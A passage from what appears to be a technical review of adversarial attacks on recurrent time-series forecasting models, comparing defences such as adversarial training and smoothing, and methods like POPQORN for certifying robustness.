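In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) trained an LSTM to predict a household's daily power use from several measurements, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The basic iterative method (BIM) raised the model's root mean squared error from 0.076 to 0.129 when it could change each input value by up to 0.05, and to 0.458 when the limit was 0.25.

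The LSTM read only one day of data at a time, as a single time step. It therefore updated its state once, and perturbations could not grow or accumulate over time. The attack evidently did not need repeated state updates or a long series.

Adding BIM examples to the training data reduced the error on perturbed data to 0.095, compared with 0.080 on clean data. A second LSTM, which predicted how many days a hard disk had left before failure, showed a larger improvement, though much of it came from the model becoming more accurate. Its error on clean data fell from 0.0715 to 0.0129. Before adversarial training, its error had reached 0.361 under BIM at the largest budget, and afterward its error on perturbed data was 0.0130.

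The paper's headline reductions in error, 72.41% and 94.81%, match a comparison of the retrained models on clean data with the original models under BIM, averaged over the budgets. If both sets of models were tested on perturbed data, the first reduction would be about 67%. Krishan and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the retrained models. Reusing perturbations computed on the original models would be a much weaker test.

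In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) compared three defences on DeepVAR, a recurrent model that forecasts ten related series together. Both attacks they used leave the target series alone and perturb the others. One uses PGD, then keeps only the perturbations to the series it changed most. The other trains a generator to produce perturbations.

The first defence trains the model on noisy inputs. The second, randomised smoothing, also averages its forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. The third trains the forecaster and an attacking generator against each other. The table gives the forecast loss with no attack and with an attacker who could change up to nine other series.

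| Data and attack | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Trained against a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PGD | 0.228 → 0.464 | 0.157 → 0.406 | 0.153 → 0.424 | 0.184 → 0.197 |
| Traffic, generator | 0.228 → 0.408 | 0.157 → 0.354 | 0.153 → 0.338 | 0.184 → 0.191 |
| Electricity, PGD | 0.285 → 0.828 | 0.229 → 0.841 | 0.218 → 0.833 | 0.215 → 0.750 |
| Electricity, generator | 0.291 → 1.032 | 0.237 → 0.814 | 0.224 → 0.892 | 0.234 → 0.647 |

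On the traffic dataset, training the model against a generator that altered its input series removed nearly all the damage from both attacks. The model was still recurrent and read the same inputs, so recurrence alone did not make the original vulnerable. On the electricity dataset, PGD added about 0.54 to the loss with or without this defence. The defended model had a lower loss under attack only because its loss was lower before the attack. When the generator could change only three series, the defended model's loss was 0.808, compared with 0.725 for the undefended model.

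Noisy training and smoothing made the model more accurate on clean data but did little to reduce the damage from PGD, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for images.

The gains from adversarial training also varied between datasets for the 2026 state space forecaster. The CERN model's improvement is evidence against the idea that convolution and pooling make a network fragile regardless of its weights, although that model is a classifier rather than a forecaster.

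### Proving that no damaging perturbation exists

In all these tests, a defence can look successful only because the attack is poor. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, introduced a method for computing certificates for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It first works out the range of values that each unit can take within the budget. Over that range, it encloses each squashing function between two straight lines. An LSTM also multiplies gates by other quantities, and the method encloses each of these products between two planes:

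$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U.$$

The method works back from the output to the first time step, replacing each nonlinear part with lines or planes that bound it. Each class's score then lies between two linear functions of the input, and an exact formula gives the minimum and maximum of these functions within a given perturbation budget. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack within that budget can succeed. A binary search finds the largest budget for which this holds.

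The standard planes for bounding a product of two numbers leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds. Suppose an input gate lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and a candidate between −0.2 and 0.4. At the centre of these ranges their product is 0.05, but the planes only bound it between −0.01 and 0.11. Doubling the width of both ranges makes this gap four times as wide. The next time step then starts from a wider range than the network can produce, and the planes there widen it again.

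Ko and colleagues measured this on LSTMs with 32 units that read handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. The table compares the average change per pixel that the method proved safe with the average change a C&W attack needed to flip the label.

| Time steps | Proved safe | Needed by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.315 | 32 |

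The smallest harmful perturbation lies somewhere between the two values, which leaves a lot of uncertainty, especially for longer sequences. The attack results are still informative because all three networks read the same image, so the number of pixels stayed fixed while the number of state updates more than tripled. The attack needed slightly larger changes with 14 steps than with 4. Unless the attack itself became weaker, more recurrence did not make these networks easier to fool, which counts against growth in the hidden state as the main cause.

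The method can also restrict changes to one time step. On digits recorded as pen movements, later points in the examples tended to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones. Each point records the movement from the previous one, so an early change displaces everything drawn after it. In one example of the digit 4, points near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second were among the most sensitive. The greater tolerance of later points is the opposite of what fading memory would predict, but the certificates may exaggerate it. An early change passes through more enclosures than a late one, so its safe range can look smaller than it is.

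Later work tries to narrow the gap. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) chooses the two planes together to minimise the volume and surface area of the region they enclose, and reports notably tighter results. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies abstraction refinement, a general technique that starts with a coarse enclosure and tightens it where a proof fails.

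Smoothing's guarantee holds for any architecture because it comes only from the added noise. Liu and colleagues proved that a perturbation of Euclidean size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ can change any cumulative probability in the smoothed forecast by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of series and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With ten series and $\sigma = 0.1$, this limit reaches 1 at a perturbation of about 0.03. For larger perturbations the limit is uninformative, since no probability can change by more than 1.

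Contraction seems to make certification easier as well. Hamelbeck and Schiffer unrolled their contracting networks and used convex optimisation to compute an upper limit on how much any change in the input could alter the output. For sequences of one step, the limit was less than 1% above the worst case found by gradient ascent, and the gap levelled off at about 30% for sequences of up to 100 steps. In a contracting network, the overestimate from early steps should shrink along with the disturbances instead of building up. However, their limit is based on the Euclidean size of the perturbation. An attacker who changes all $T$ values of a single series by $\epsilon$ makes a perturbation of size $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, so the guarantee still weakens as the series gets longer, even though the early values have almost no effect on the final output.
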